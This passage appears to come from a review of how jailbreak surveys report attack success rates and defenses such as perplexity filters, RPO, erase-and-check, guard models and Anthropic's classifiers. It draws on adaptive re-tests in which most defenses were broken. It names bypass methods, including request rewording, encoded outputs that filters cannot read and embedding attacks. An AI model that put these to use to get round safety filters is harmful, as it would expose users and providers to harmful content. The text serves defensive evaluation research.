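| Rate with no attack | 4% with the same 20 tries |
| Rate with the attack | 38% of requests (95% interval: 31–45%) |

Two attacks are comparable if their entries in a survey match on everything except the attack and its results. The judge's error rates should also be similar for both attacks, or the survey should correct for them. Confidence intervals matter because many tests are small. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two attacks may be chance.

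Survey authors often can't fill in these details. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. Without a record of every response, nobody can recalculate the rate with a different judge or fewer tries. A survey can write "not reported" in the empty cells and rank only attacks tested under the same conditions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries where the records exist, which would let readers compare two attacks at however many tries they think an attacker has.

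## How surveys report defenses that were later broken

A defense's reported results depend on the tester's choices as much as attack success rates do. Surveys usually repeat the result from the paper that introduced the defense. By the time a developer reads the survey, someone else may have tested the defense and found that it barely works.

Yi and colleagues judge every class of defense in their 2024 survey, which makes it useful for studying this problem. They divide defenses into prompt-level methods, which check or change the prompt, and model-level methods, which are supposed to change the model. Only two of the five model-level classes, safety fine-tuning and RLHF, do change it. The other three leave the weights unchanged and analyze the model's gradients or output probabilities, have the model revise its own answer, or use a second model to do the checking. A developer who rents a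 model and can't alter it might skip this half of the chapter and miss guard models, which would suit them well.

### Defenses that work on the prompt

Perplexity filters block text that is too improbable. For a text $W$ of $n$ tokens, a language model's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt could miss an optimized suffix, even though the suffix's tokens are much less probable than ordinary ones. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, which gives a perplexity of 20. Adding a suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, raises the perplexity only to about 37. Jain and colleagues also computed the perplexity of shorter stretches of text, where a suffix stands out more. Yi and colleagues call perplexity filters promising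 against attacks like GCG but warn that they often block harmless prompts.

Perturbation methods rely on the fact that some jailbreaks fail when the prompt is slightly changed. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and follows the majority result. RA-LLM removes random words instead, and treats the prompt as malicious if the model refuses enough of the copies.

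If the random changes defeat an attack on 70% of copies, and the results for each copy are independent, a majority vote over 11 copies defeats the attack about 92% of the time. But voting makes the defense weaker when the changes defeat the attack on fewer than half of the copies. A readable role-play might survive a few typing errors, so that the changes defeat it on only 30% of copies. The vote then defeats it about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy.

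Yi and colleagues write that perturbation methods are "currently the mainstream for jailbreak defense". A developer could easily read this statement about popularity as a recommendation. They list two drawbacks, neither of which involves an attacker who knows about the defense: the changes can make a prompt harder to read, and a random search may not find a good change.

Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the request alone. As long as the filter flags that version, the defense blocks the attack whatever the suffix is. Yi and colleagues describe the procedure but not this guarantee, which is the main reason to use the defense.

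The guarantee fails if the suffix is longer than the defense is prepared to erase, and it doesn't cover attacks that reword the request. Checking every version can also take a long time, since there are 19,600 ways to erase three tokens from a 50-token prompt, so the method's developers worked on faster variants. More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts after checking 21 versions of each.

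Robust prompt optimization (RPO) uses gradients to find a suffix that makes a model refuse a collection of known jailbreaks. An application adds this suffix to its users' prompts. RPO in effect applies GCG's method to defense. Yi and colleagues report that it works against both handwritten and gradient-based attacks. They classify it as a perturbation method, although the suffix is fixed.

Their assessment of defensive system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, has held up better. They write that these prompts protect against many kinds of attack with little overhead but can fail against attacks designed for them. The same warning applies to RPO's suffix, but a reader who looks up RPO won't see it because it is in the summary of a different class of defenses.

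### Defenses that work on the model

Safety fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Yi and colleagues call it direct and effective, but warn that the model may forget other things it has learned, that good examples are expensive to collect, and that too many of them make the model refuse harmless requests. They also note that an attacker who can fine-tune the model again can undo the training with a few harmful examples. They say much the same about RLHF, and add that it is slow. These caveats are sound, but they omit the most obvious one, that most of the attacks in the survey's other half are prompts that got past models with this training.

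Yi and colleagues give better caveats for defenses based on gradient and probability analysis, which look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model or change how it picks its next word. They warn that a detector trained on one dataset may fail on other data, and that an attacker can target the detector. For self-refinement, where the model criticizes and corrects its own answer, they point out that a model with poor safety training may not detect a problem in its answer.

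Guard models are guardrails built on a separate model, and Meta's Llama Guard is the main example. Yi and colleagues write that guard models are "robust against most prompt-based attacks", though they note that an attacker might work out which detector is in use or interfere with the messages between the two models. In their chapter on attacks, they report that PRP, a method built to get past guard models, does so effectively, but their entry on guard models doesn't mention it. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey of image classifiers had a similar fault in its entry on defensive distillation.

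### What later tests found

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive tests of twelve defenses. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly found success rates near zero. Attacks on RPO succeeded 96% of the time in one test and 98% in another, and attacks on Circuit Breakers, a method that trains the model against known attacks, succeeded 100% of the time. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters tested, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant. On a selection of the defenses, automated attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded in all of them.

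Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain these results. But they tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses, including the four filters, against prompt injections. A survey of jailbreaks that reported twelve broken defenses without making this distinction would overstate the evidence about jailbreaks. Surveys also can't use the success rates to rank the defenses, because the tests used different sets of tasks.

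Of the twelve, only RPO appears in the chapter by Yi and colleagues. For some of the others in that chapter, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide a more recent test. They ran 19 attacks on undefended models and chose five to represent the rest. They then sorted 15 defenses and their combinations into groups, kept up to four in each group that did the least harm to ordinary answers, and tested those against the five attacks. They measured how far each defense reduced the success of each attack, and averaged the reductions:

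$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a-\mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a}$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ are the success rates of attack $a$ without and with the defense. Falls from 80% to 40% and from 20% to 10% both count as a 50% reduction.

The table also draws on *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of guardrails. A self-reminder is a fixed instruction that tells the model to answer responsibly. For comparison, the table includes Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection.

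| Defense | Authors' claim | Survey's wording | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2023: detects GCG's garbled suffixes | Yi and colleagues, 2024: "promising" against attacks like GCG, with many false alarms | 2026: reduced the success of five attacks by 19.2% on average |
| Self-reminder | 2023: makes jailbreaks of ChatGPT much less successful | Dong and colleagues, 2024: "significantly reduce the success rate of jailbreak attacks" | 2026: reduction of 18.1% |
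| Llama Guard | 2023: sorts prompts and responses into categories of harm | Yi and colleagues, 2024, on guard models in general: "robust against most prompt-based attacks" | 2026: reduction of 67.0% when checking outputs |
| RPO | 2024: protects against known and unknown jailbreaks | Dong and colleagues, 2024: "enhances robustness comprehensively and effectively" | 2025: adaptive attacks succeeded 96–98% of the time; 2026: reduction of 2.2% |
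| Meta SecAlign | 2025: 2% of prompt injections succeed | Too recent for either survey | 2025: adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time |

The result for the perplexity filter doesn't contradict the survey. Yi and colleagues called such filters "promising" but said only that they work against attacks like GCG, and three of the five attacks that Luo and Han used consist of ordinary readable text.

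The result for RPO does contradict the surveys. Dong and colleagues also wrote that RPO only slightly harmed normal use. Luo and Han measured this harm by having a judge model compare the defended model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. RPO lowered the defended model's win rate by 16.3%, one of the largest drops for any single defense they tested.

All the 2026 reductions were measured on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, against published attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. An attacker who knew about Llama Guard would probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

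### How the claim about RPO spread

RPO's developers said that it protected models against attacks they hadn't used in building it. This claim depends on which attacks they held back for the test, which models they used, and whether the attacker knew about the suffix. Yi and colleagues reported only part of this information, naming the two kinds of attack that RPO had faced. Dong and colleagues reported none of it and stated the conclusion as fact, so someone who read only their survey couldn't tell that the evidence came from RPO's own developers.

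Dong and colleagues do cite independent evidence earlier in the same chapter, where they describe a study in which three external guardrails, including OpenAI's moderation service and Nvidia's NeMo, only slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks. Their table of the capabilities of six guardrail packages leaves the robustness row blank for all of them. They were skeptical of products that other researchers had tested, but relied on the original paper when describing a new method that nobody else had tested.

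A survey's layout can make it harder to see that a defense was later broken. The overview table by Yi and colleagues describes classes of defense rather than individual defenses and has no column for test results, so it would not need to change if a defense such as RPO later failed.

The authors also have little to gain from a table that lists each defense with its independent tests. In mid-2024 most of the cells for those tests would have been empty, and a table full of gaps looks less finished than one full of descriptions. But the gaps would have told a developer which defenses had only their inventors' word behind them. An up-to-date entry for RPO could be quite short:

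One defense adds an optimized suffix that tells the model to refuse. In 2024, its developers reported that it protected against known and new attacks. In October 2025, independent adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96–98% of the time. In 2026 results, it reduced the success of five published attacks by 2% on two older models.

### Whether newer surveys changed their verdicts

Peng and colleagues revised their survey to cover work through 2026, so they could have included the failure of RPO, but they don't cite Nasr and colleagues. In their chapter on defenses, they still write that RPO makes models more robust against "known and unknown jailbreaks". In a section on research gaps, however, they write that it "has limitations against unknown attacks". They then recommend it in their conclusion as an example of a prompt-level defense.

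Some of their other verdicts are hard to use for different reasons. They correctly say that perplexity filters are insufficient on their own, but they cite a study by Wei and colleagues, who attacked GPT-4 and Claude and didn't set out to test such filters. A later section gives more relevant evidence, a version of AutoDAN that writes readable prompts and evades the filters. They also report that Prompt Adversarial Tuning kept "a high benign answer rate of 80%", but most companies would consider a product broken if it failed to properly answer one in five harmless requests.

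The survey describes the newest defenses most favorably. LLM Salting, from the security company Sophos, slightly rotates the internal direction that controls a model's refusals, so that a jailbreak prepared on one copy of the model fails on another. Peng and colleagues write that it works much better than standard fine-tuning and doesn't make the model less useful. SafeBehavior checks the user's intention, then the answer, and rewrites doubtful answers. They write that it beat seven leading defenses. They don't give a success rate for either defense or say whether the attackers knew about it. Both may turn out to work well, but RPO was described in similar terms in 2024.

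The surveys' general conclusions are more cautious than their entries on individual defenses. They state that no single layer of defense gives complete coverage, that adversarial training may fail against new kinds of attack, and that stronger defenses tend to refuse more harmless requests. All of this fits the results of Nasr and colleagues. But a developer choosing a defense will look up the entries, which are still based on the original papers.

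This is only one survey, and others from 2026 may handle the re-tests better, though citing them wouldn't be enough by itself. Luo and Han cite Nasr and colleagues in their introduction, but only for the general point that attackers keep changing their methods, even though RPO is among the defenses they go on to test.

### The defenders' reply

People who build defenses can fairly object that Nasr and colleagues set a very high standard by assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. The researchers also say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defense was to break, so their results can't distinguish a defense that fails after ten minutes from one that fails after a week.

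A defense that makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed, but still possible, may be worth having on a commercial service and nearly worthless in a model that anyone can download. Suppose a defense lowers the chance that a single try succeeds from 50% to 1%. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed in either case, but will need 100 tries on average instead of 2. A provider that watches for repeated violations may close the attacker's account long before the hundredth try. If the attacker is running an open-weight model at home, the extra tries only take more time.

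Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that filters are useful but limited, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. They also found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Luo and Han make the best case for combining defenses. Their most secure arrangement uses two filters on the prompt, a self-reminder, and three guard models on the answer. It reduced the success of the five attacks by 97.4% on average, but the model's win rate on ordinary requests fell by 9.2% and each answer took about two seconds longer. Two prompt filters alone reduced attack success by 86.7% with no noticeable delay.

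Luo and Han then tried the most secure arrangement on two newer models and a different set of 200 harmful requests. It reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. Without the defenses, neither model had refused any of the harmless prompts. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because the attacks rarely worked on them in trial runs, which suggests that large providers already stop most published single-prompt attacks.

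Their figures also show that the layers overlap. Two of the prompt filters reduced attack success by 54.0% and 70.1% when used alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would let through 46.0% × 29.9%, or about 14%, for a reduction of 86%, but the measured reduction was 82.3%. By the same calculation, two of the guard models should have reached 90% together, but they reached 83.7%. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and many tries. But it suggests that some attacks get past both filters more often than chance would predict, and an attacker who knew about the filters would look for more of those attacks.

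This study did not test attackers who adapt to the defense. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they admit that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defense would look like cherry-picking, and that trying every attack on every defense would take too many resources. The first argument is weak, because a real attacker will pick whatever works best against the defense in place. The study also allowed each attack at most 80 tries per request. The 97.4% figure is good evidence about people who copy published jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about someone willing to spend a week on the problem.

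Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of effort. In January 2025 it described its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

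The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built another. In automated tests, the new version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened it to public attack in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, but breaking it took far more work than copying a prompt from a website.

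Anthropic described a successor in January 2026. The older output filter judged each answer separately, which attackers could exploit, so the new one reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A filter that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

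These are a company's results for its own product, and Nasr and colleagues didn't include it among the twelve defenses they tested. The results are still more useful to a survey than the usual claim for a new defense, because Anthropic stated what it was trying to stop, how long people tried to get past it, and how it inconvenienced ordinary users. A survey that reported only "4.4% attack success" would omit most of that, including that someone had already got through.

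## Which lessons from image classifiers reached the language-model surveys

The failures of language-model defenses followed a pattern researchers already knew from image classifiers. In October 2023, three months after the GCG attack appeared, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that the pattern was about to repeat. They blamed much of the earlier trouble on researchers who were slow to adopt good testing practices. Later testers had often exposed weak image defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published.

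### The warning and its conditions

Schwinn and colleagues ask for a complete threat model, which for them includes the attacker's goal, the attack settings and the test set. Leaving out a detail, such as how many tokens the attacker may change, can make results from two papers differ considerably. They list six choices that anyone testing a language model must make and report.

| Choice | Most restricted | Least restricted |
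|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Written to stop the attack under test | None |
| User's prompt | Attacker adds text to a fixed request | Attacker controls the whole prompt |
| Type of input | Text only | Images or sound as well |
| Target | One exact response | Any unwanted behavior |
| Token budget | A set number of tokens | No limit |
| Stage of the attack | Ordinary text | The model's embeddings |

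They advise testers to keep these restrictions as loose as is realistic, because a defense tested under narrow conditions is more likely to fail when someone relaxes them. For test sets, they instead recommend a simple, narrow set that everyone uses, which makes results comparable and leaves less room for mistakes. They accept that developers may tune their defenses to such a set, and suggest adding new requests over time. If a defense does much worse on the new requests, its developers probably overfitted to the old ones. This advice is sensible, although AdvBench, the set they had in mind, has faults.

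Schwinn and colleagues used erase-and-check to show how easily a test can go wrong. This defense deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Its developers had published it with a mathematical guarantee about a month after GCG. The guarantee assumes that the attacker starts from a request the filter recognizes as harmful and only adds text to it. An attacker who can also choose the request doesn't have to start from one the filter recognizes. Schwinn's team used this gap to get a harmful response past the filter with less than a day's work, though they reported only one example and the defense's code wasn't yet available.

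Their conclusion that the guarantee is broken is too strong. The guarantee still holds for added text, and Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019 that an attack beyond a defense's stated limits shouldn't count as a break. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within those limits, so a developer shouldn't rely on the guarantee.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked embeddings, which requires access to the model's weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat began to comply with every harmful request in their test, after an average of 8.8 optimization steps. They counted an agreeable opening as a success, and some responses soon broke down into repetition, so the 100% rate overstates how much usable harmful content the model produced. Still, because the attack was so fast, they questioned whether anyone can secure an open-weight model against the person running it.

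### What five surveys kept

A survey that applied the lessons from image classifiers would state a threat model, separate static from adaptive tests, and report the worst result for each defense. The table compares five surveys on these points.

| Survey | Threat model | Static and adaptive tests | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues, 2023 | Access, point of entry, type of attack and goal | Introduction mentions adaptive attacks; table of defenses has no column for the kind of test | Described for output filters; table of defenses has no results |
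| Yi and colleagues, 2024 | Attacker's access only | Not separated; some warnings about attacks aimed at a defense | Success rate is an average over prompts |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Attacker's goal, as a formula | Prompt-injection test used a fixed public set | Formula takes the best possible prompt |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 version | List of goals, some outside their definition of a jailbreak | Attacker's knowledge missing for the newest defenses | No success rates for the newest defenses |
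| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Image categories don't record partial access | No discussion of attackers who adapt to JailGuard | No before-and-after rates for image defenses |

Shayegani and colleagues state the main lesson most clearly, writing in their introduction that defenses for earlier models proved "of limited effectiveness against new attacks that adapt to them". They cite a 2016 paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, so they knew of at least one of the re-evaluations. They also explain that output filters do badly in the worst case, because an attacker can have the model disguise its output in a form the attacker can decode but the filter can't read.

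Shayegani and colleagues apply the lesson unevenly in their chapter on defenses. They call adversarial training effective but add that nobody knows whether it can stop every kind of attack, which is a fair summary. For models that accept images, they suggest that denoising or smoothing could "eliminate adversarial noise while preserving legitimate information". Five years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a similar image-processing defense to zero. Shayegani and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the 2019 testing advice, so they omit the lesson where it applies most directly. They do offer these methods only as possibilities, since they knew of no defenses designed for multimodal language models, and they warn that "no defense strategy is entirely foolproof".

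Yi et al. cite none of the three main re-evaluation papers (Athalye et al., 2018; Carlini et al., 2019; Tramèr et al., 2020). They come closest to a full threat model in their account of prompt-level defenses, where they write that "the prompt becomes the only variable both the attackers and defenders can control". That sentence covers what the attacker can change, but not how many tries the attacker gets or whether the attacker knows about the defense.

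They do warn that defensive system prompts are "vulnerable when the adversary designs purposeful attacks", and that similar attacks can "hijack the detecting process" in defenses that analyze gradients. The image re-evaluations suggest that every defense needs an adaptive test, but a reader could take these warnings to apply only to the classes they mention.

Their measure of success also favors the defender, because they divide the number of successful jailbreak prompts by the number of all jailbreak prompts. If three attacks each work on a different 20 of the same 100 requests, the measure gives 60/300, or 20%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 60% of the requests. The rule that Carlini and colleagues proposed for images would give 60%.

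Yi and colleagues also treat a weak attack as evidence of a strong model. They write that gradient-based methods "have not proven effective" on well-trained models such as Llama-2-chat, because AutoDAN's best success rate was only 35%. Even that rate means harmful answers to about a third of the requests. Nine months earlier, Schwinn and colleagues had used gradients to make the smallest version of the same model begin to comply with every request. Yi and colleagues don't cite that paper, so their entry on erase-and-check omits the paper's attack on that defense.

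They are similarly optimistic about attacks that put a request inside a story, a set of examples or a piece of code. They write that once a model has had safety training against such attacks, "these attacks can be mitigated effectively", but they cite no test in support. Training on known attacks may well stop those attacks, but only an adaptive test can show whether it also stops the versions an attacker would write next.

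The later surveys didn't steadily improve on this. Wang and colleagues define the worst case best, because their formula uses the most successful prompt an attacker could find. No tester can search every prompt, so a measured success rate will usually be lower than the one in the formula. Peng and colleagues had an easier task than earlier survey writers, since by 2026 they could have cited adaptive tests of language-model defenses directly, but they omitted the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

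### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Survey authors have a partial excuse, because language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Rando and colleagues argue this in a paper whose four authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who ran many of the image re-evaluations. The paper lists seven difficulties that language models have added to research on attacks and defenses, six of which affect jailbreaks. The seventh, deciding where one piece of training data ends and another begins, matters more for questions such as whether a model has memorized a document.

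Jailbreak research lacks both a formal definition of harm and a natural limit on the attacker. Image researchers needed a limit because the right label depends on the picture. Someone who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and gets the label "dog", hasn't fooled the classifier. Researchers therefore used a small distance between two images as a stand-in for "still the same picture". With a jailbreak, the forbidden output is forbidden whatever the user typed, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve anything about the input. Role-play, gibberish and very long prompts all count as jailbreaks, and researchers have no common scale for comparing them.

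Attackers may even alter a language model, retraining it until it stops refusing. This is a serious attack because the attacker wants the harmful answers and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else. Retraining an image classifier to give wrong labels would be pointless as an attack, because anyone with enough access to do so could already ruin it.

Searching for the worst input is also difficult. A text attacker has to change whole tokens at a time and has no exact measure of harm to maximize. Most automated methods therefore maximize a substitute, such as the probability that the response begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random and say that humans still find the best attacks.

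Nasr and colleagues' results only partly support this. In their comparison, people did better than automated attacks, but the automated attacks still usually succeeded. Automated search can therefore produce strong attacks on language models, but a failed search is much less reliable as proof of safety, because the search itself may have been poor.

Without a defined set of attacks, a developer also cannot prove that a defense works. According to Rando and colleagues, existing defenses consist of training on known attacks, training against disturbances inside the model, adding separate classifiers, and randomly altering the input. They write that none of these gives a security claim that can be formally analyzed. Erase-and-check is a partial exception, but its guarantee does not cover attacks that reword the request.

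They also describe a problem with judges that the surveys rarely mention. If a defense includes an output filter similar to the judge, the two will make the same mistakes. Suppose an undefended model gives 100 harmful responses and the judge can recognize 80 of them. A filter built on the same model as the judge would block those 80 and let through the other 20, which the judge would mark as harmless. The measured success rate would be zero, even though 20 harmful responses reached the user.

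Providers change closed models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders can't see. When an attack stops working, a researcher can't tell whether the provider retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that particular prompt. Image researchers could usually download the exact model from the original paper and rerun the attack.

### Four objections

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from a deliberately simple problem, making tiny changes to pixels, to the real one. Researchers could invent similarly simple problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept much of this view. They think demonstrations of real weaknesses are valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly,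 but they want scientific papers to concentrate on narrower problems with measurable answers.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Some researchers have looked for a direction in the model's internal representations that signals such an output, so they can block it in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so there may be no single forbidden output to block. They add that similar detectors looked promising for images until Carlini and Wagner broke them in 2017. The first reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on language models behaving like image classifiers.

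Supporters of layered defenses argue that a company doesn't need a perfect model if its filters make failure rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic made one such system easier to test by opening its Constitutional Classifiers to public attack, and it reported the results, including a universal jailbreak. Outsiders still couldn't examine the filters, so they had less information than the researchers who re-tested image defenses.

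The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. In Luo and Han's trial runs, published attacks rarely worked on the strongest commercial models, which supports this objection. Rando and colleagues concede that it may be generally true, but they think developers have made the average attack less successful while doing little to stop the worst attacks by determined attackers. This claim is more moderate than the one in the title of their 2026 version, that the field "is not making any progress". The evidence supports the moderate claim, since a defense that takes thousands of hours to break is better than one that takes an afternoon, even if both eventually fail.

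### What carries over, and what replaces the bound

Most of the advice from image research also applies to language models. A survey of language models can use the same rules about stating a threat model, assuming an informed attacker, combining the results of several attacks, and noting in a defense's entry when an attack has broken it.

Other rules don't apply to jailbreaks, such as the requirement that a person shouldn't notice the change to the input. Proofs that cover only small distances between images also have no direct use for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One of the 2019 checks, that an attack without limits should always succeed, is impractical for someone who can only send text to a model. A researcher with the weights can approximate this check by attacking the embeddings. If that attack fails on an ordinary open-weight model, the attack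 code is probably faulty.

The remaining rules need a substitute for something that language models lack.

| Image classifiers | Substitute for language models |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of the change | Limit on the attacker's tries, computing power or time |
| Wrong label | Judge with known error rates, unrelated to the defense |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | Quality of ordinary answers, and refusals of harmless requests |
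| Gradient attack | Several automated methods and human attackers |
| Downloadable model | Exact version and date, with an open-weight model for comparison |

The limit on the attacker is the hardest to replace, because the image version did two things at once. It kept the picture recognizable, and it gave researchers a scale of attack strength. Jailbreaks need only the scale, and a budget can supply one. Let $\mathcal{A}(B)$ be all the attacks that cost at most $B$, let $q_i$ be one of $n$ harmful requests, and let the judge $J$ return 1 if the model $M$ answers it and 0 if not. The worst-case success rate is then

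$$S(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} J\big(q_i,\, M(a(q_i))\big)$$

This rate stays the same or rises as the budget grows, as an image classifier's error does when the permitted change grows. A tester can plot the rate at several budgets, much as Biggio and Roli recommended for images. If the judge makes no mistakes, each measured point is a lower bound on the true rate, because the tester has tried only some of the attacks the budget allows.

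The right attack budget depends on the product. Schwinn and colleagues' token limit is easy to enforce in a laboratory and suits the narrow scientific problems that Rando and colleagues want, but a real user can type as much as the service accepts. A limit on the number of tries is more realistic for a commercial chatbot, while computing power and working time matter more for an open-weight model. Anthropic measured working time when it counted the hours spent attacking its classifiers, though an expert can do more in an hour than a beginner.

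All of these budgets are harder to check afterward than the old limit. Anyone with the original and altered images can measure the distance between them, even years later. But a successful jailbreak prompt doesn't show how many prompts failed before it, so a survey can report how much effort an attack took only if the original researchers recorded it.

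## Systematization papers at security venues compared with machine-learning surveys

Several of the reviews discussed so far have "SoK" in their titles, for systematization of knowledge. Security conferences publish these papers alongside original research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has included them since 2010, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that collects them. Other conferences followed, most recently the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. The systematization by Papernot and colleagues, which Akhtar and Mian cited only in passing, was an early one on machine learning. SoKs on jailbreaks are more reliable than ordinary surveys partly because security conferences set stricter rules, but most of the difference comes from experiments, which the rules don't require.

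### What the venues ask for

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy says in its 2027 call for papers that a systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper should offer an important new viewpoint on an established research area, strong evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a comprehensive new taxonomy. The organizers may reject, without a full review, a survey that offers none of these. The program committee holds SoK papers to the same standards as other submissions, but accepts them for their treatment of existing work and their value to the community, not for new research results. ACM ASIACCS, another security conference, also says in its call for papers that it judges SoK papers by their value to the community.

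The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy limits the main text to 13 pages, which gives authors a reason to choose a narrow subject. With each accepted paper, the symposium publishes a short statement of why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain, and the authors may reply. Authors who find a vulnerability must normally tell the affected company before the review process ends.

Machine-learning venues have different requirements. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges every submission on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It doesn't require a new viewpoint, though it gives a special certificate to unusually thorough or insightful surveys. The preprint server arXiv used to post computer-science surveys without peer review, but since October 2025 it has required a journal or conference to accept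 them first. Yi and colleagues posted their survey in July 2024, before this change.

Authors add the SoK label to their titles when they submit, so the label on a preprint doesn't mean that a committee has accepted it. Wang and colleagues' review of guardrails does appear in the proceedings of the 2026 symposium.

### How Wang and colleagues describe a guardrail

The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues has six dimensions, which amount to six questions about a guardrail:

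1. Does it act before the model answers, while the model is writing, or afterward?
2. Does it use fixed rules, a small trained model, or a language model?
3. Does it examine single tokens, a whole prompt or response, or a whole conversation?
4. Does it stay the same, or adjust as it runs?
5. Does it need access to the protected model's internals?
6. Can it explain its decisions?

A company that rents a closed model can use the fifth question to rule out any guardrail that needs access to the model's gradients. The third question matters for attacks that escalate gradually, because a filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of the messages.

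Wang and colleagues add a condition to their formula for a jailbreak, where $P$ is the attacker's prompt, $R$ the response and $G$ the harmful goal. If $D$ equals 1 when the guardrail blocks an exchange and 0 when it lets the exchange through, the attacker's best chance is

$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)}\big[D(P,R)=0 \ \text{ and } \ \text{JUDGE}(R,G)=\text{True}\big]$$

For any one prompt, the probability of a successful attack on the whole system is the chance of passing the guardrail multiplied by the chance that an exchange that passes is harmful. If 20% of attempts get through and a quarter of those produce harmful content, the success rate for the whole system is 5%. An attacker can't improve the two factors independently, because wording that gets past the guardrail may also confuse the model or weaken the jailbreak.

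Wang and colleagues assess guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Security covers the pass rate and the success rate, efficiency covers the extra time and computing resources the guardrail needs, and utility depends on how many harmless requests it blocks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a guardrail blocks. On most services nearly all prompts are harmless, so even a 2% rate can mean blocking a very large number of them, though it looks small next to a detection rate of 90%.

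Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. A million prompts then include 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. The guardrail catches 900 of the attacks and blocks 2% of the harmless prompts, which is 19,980. With $\pi$ as the share of prompts that are attacks, $d$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false positive rate, the share of blocked prompts that are really attacks is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{900}{900 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.3\%$$

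About 22 of every 23 blocked prompts are harmless. Raising detection to 100% would hardly help, since attacks would still make up only 4.8% of blocked prompts. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the blocked prompts to be attacks.

Researchers need a large test to measure a rate that low. If a guardrail blocks none of 805 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,700 blocked prompts per million. The measured rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Luo and Han's strictest arrangement blocked about 8% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, but ordinary traffic contains few such prompts.

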